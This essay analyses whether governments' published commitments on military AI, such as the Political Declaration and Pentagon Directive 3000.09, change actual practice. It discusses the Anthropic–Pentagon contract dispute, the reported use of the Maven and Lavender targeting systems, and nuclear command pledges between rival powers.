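Repeating the principle would add little. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. The Arms Control Association calls some of the same statements "commitments", but found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026)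 likewise calls for agreements that turn it into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard might be a rule that officers must confirm any attack an AI system reports with a separate sensor that does not depend on the same software. A state that adopted and described such a rule would go beyond what its rivals already assumed.

### National policies after endorsement

States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to implement it, but the national policies they publish afterwards may not result from the endorsement. Several countries have published national policies since 2023. Canada endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, and its defence department released an AI strategy in March 2024. A ministry rarely writes and approves a strategy in four months, so Canadian officials had almost certainly begun before the endorsement. They may have endorsed the Declaration partly because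 it matched what they were already drafting.

States outside these agreements have written policies too. India, which has endorsed neither the Declaration nor any of the REAIM texts, launched a framework in October 2024 for evaluating whether its armed forces' AI is trustworthy. Russia, Britain and Singapore published their main documents before any joint text existed.

A simple count of policies could mislead. If defence ministries with large staffs are more likely both to endorse the Declaration and to write policies, endorsers would tend to have more policies even if endorsement itself had no effect.

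| | Endorsers with a policy | Non-endorsers with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large defence ministries | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Small defence ministries | 1 of 15 (7%) | 8 of 118 (7%) |
| All states | 21 of 55 (38%) | 18 of 138 (13%) |

In this example, endorsers are almost three times as likely as other states to have a policy, but ministries of the same size are equally likely to have one whether or not their governments endorsed. A useful comparison would match states by the size of their forces and by whether they already had a draft policy, as Simmons and Hopkins matched countries in their study of the IMF treaty. It would also need a definition of "policy", and should not give a ten-page strategy that praises innovation the same weight as an instruction specific enough for an engineer to violate.

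As with the IMF treaty, some governments may also have acted early because they expected to sign, and only drafts and internal memos could reveal this. Counting would at least be easier if the endorsing states kept their promise to release information about how they implement the Declaration and published it in one place, with dates.

Afina found that states at the 2024 regional consultations wanted to move beyond norms, principles and political commitments. They asked for regular ways to exchange knowledge, including technical detail on data, computing power and opaque models, and for help bringing engineers and policy officials together. A year after the first REAIM summit, many governments apparently had principles but did not yet know how to apply them. The joint texts may have created some of this demand, but they may equally have attracted officials who were already looking for help.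 The consultations provide no way to tell these explanations apart.

### What the Pentagon's directive changed

The United States has the longest record of a published position on military AI and the institutions behind it. In 2012, Directive 3000.09 created a new procedure that requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Many weapons are exempt, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision.

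The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that have gone through this review, so outsiders cannot count approvals and refusals. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret. The directive might have discouraged officials from proposing such weapons, engineers might have designed them to fit an exemption, or programme managers might not have known that the rule applied to them. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in 2022 that confusion about the directive was still widespread in the department, ten years after it came out. That confusion probably kept the directive from having its full effect.

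The January 2023 revision improved the review procedure by setting up a working group to advise officials and bringing in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It also widened the exemptions from review to cover supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These changes came before the first version of the Political Declaration, so the Declaration cannot have caused them.

Congress has since demanded some of the information that foreign governments lack. One law requires the Pentagon to tell legislators when it changes the directive, and another, from December 2024, requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the public versions of these reports include numbers, they will provide the first regular evidence of whether the review blocks any weapons.

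Practice can also change while the text stays the same. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons by about half. The armed services do much of their own testing, so the cut did not necessarily halve the number of tests. But the directive still required rigorous testing, and a Chinese analyst who read only the directive would not have known that one of the offices overseeing that testing had shrunk. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 at least gave foreign governments public notice that the text would change.

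The directive probably changed American institutions, since officials had to set up the review and staff it, but how much it changed the weapons is uncertain. The evidence that joint declarations changed any military's purchases or tests is much weaker. A contract or test manual from an endorsing state would be good initial evidence if it cited the Declaration and differed from what the ministry required before.

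It may also be too early to find an effect on practice. Perry World House argues that militaries absorb AI much more slowly than companies develop it, because militaries have to work it into training, doctrine and routines. An army that adopted new principles in 2024 might not buy the first system designed to meet them until the end of the decade.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, tested how binding the published policy is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not allow the Pentagon to use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not intend to use them for either prohibited purpose, and that a private company should not set limits on military operations. When talks failed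 at the end of February, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the dispute went to court.

Directive 3000.09 did not rule out what Anthropic feared, which left the two sides with more to argue about. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It is also a policy rather than a law, so a use that breaks it could still be lawful, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier that wants a limit to last therefore has reason to put it in the contract.

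OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at that time, published contract language that cites the directive by its 2023 date. According to OpenAI, that version's standards continue to apply even if the policy later changes. If a court agreed, a published position would have become an obligation to a private company, though still not to any foreign state. Outsiders have seen only the passages OpenAI chose to release.

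The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces operate. Its refusal to accept Anthropic's limits is not evidence that it planned to cross them. But Anthropic worked closely with the department and still did not consider the published policy enough. A rival government knows less about American practice and has more to lose if it wrongly trusts that policy.

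### Published positions and reported use in war

The Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 airstrikes on Iran, began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone footage. It now combines information from many sources and helps commanders plan strikes. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision about what to strike, and that AI shortened work from hours or days to seconds.

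This account is consistent with everything the United States has published, mainly because those texts require little of a system like Maven. Directive 3000.09 may not cover software that only recommends targets, and a report of an airstrike would not show whether the United States had taken the measures in the Political Declaration, such as training users.

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets in a day. Ten teams working around the clock and dividing the list equally would have about 14 minutes for each target, and two teams would have just under three. An outsider who counts 500 explosions the next morning cannot tell how many teams the army used, or whether they rejected half of 1,000 recommendations or accepted all of 500. The army would have exercised a good deal of judgement in the first case and perhaps none in the second, although it kept a person in charge in both.

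Israel endorsed the Political Declaration, and its officers have described how it used AI in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that used data on Gaza's residents to mark suspected members of armed groups. The officers said that it marked up to 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

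The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts involve a person but differ on what that person did, and a pledge of human control does not help decide between them. Even if everything the officers said is true, Israel could still argue that it took the "appropriate care" the Declaration calls for.

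The Israeli case also does not clearly show whether endorsement changes practice, because the officers mainly described the first weeks of the war, in October and November 2023, when states were still endorsing the Declaration's final text. A fair test would compare how the same army used the same kind of software in similar fighting before and after its government endorsed the Declaration. But armies seldom fight two similar wars a few years apart, and the software would have changed in between.

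More is known about Israel's practice than America's, but that alone does not show that Israel's was worse. Much of the apparent difference in conduct could come from differences in what was leaked. The Israeli evidence came from six officers who spoke against their own army's interest, which makes their accounts valuable, but six people cannot describe a whole war. The American evidence comes largely from commanders who had strong reasons to reassure the public.

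Some facts will stay hidden unless the armed forces release them, including how many recommendations officers rejected, how long they took, what they saw on the screen, and how the software's targets compared with those that analysts would have picked alone. Logs could supply most of this information, and an inquiry or a court might one day obtain them. Even complete logs would not show how the officers would have acted if their government had never published a position. For that, investigators would need something like a note in which a legal adviser stopped a practice and gave the published policy as the reason.

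### What rivals seem to believe

A position could also matter by changing a rival's beliefs, even if it changed nothing at home. Researchers could test this by having military officers read about the same foreign weapon and telling a randomly chosen group that its owner had pledged human control. All the officers would then estimate how likely it was that the weapon could attack on its own. However, few Chinese or Russian officers could answer freely, and students or members of the public would be poor substitutes because they do not see intelligence reports and would not be held responsible for being wrong.

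In two table-top exercises run by Saltini's project, experts from the five nuclear powers worked through crises in which one side believed that its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using other AI tools. The design treats such suspicion as dangerous whether or not it is correct, but the project did not measure whether published positions change military practice. To learn whether pledges help, the organisers could run the same crisis twice, include the adversary's pledge in only one version, and compare how often the players escalate.

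Governments' conduct offers some indirect evidence. In November 2025, a year after Biden and Xi's joint affirmation, the United States accused China in a statement to the UN committee of building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely". Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The pledge has not produced general trust. But the American complaint was about the number of weapons, and Washington could believe that a person would make China's launch decision and still fear the size of its arsenal.

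Believing the pledge may also have little practical value, because it covers only the decision, not the software that warns China's leader of an attack. RSIS points out that little real data exists to train or test such systems, and that officers under pressure may rely too heavily on a machine that seems objective. A statement about how China confirms a warning would reassure American planners much more than another promise about who gives the order.
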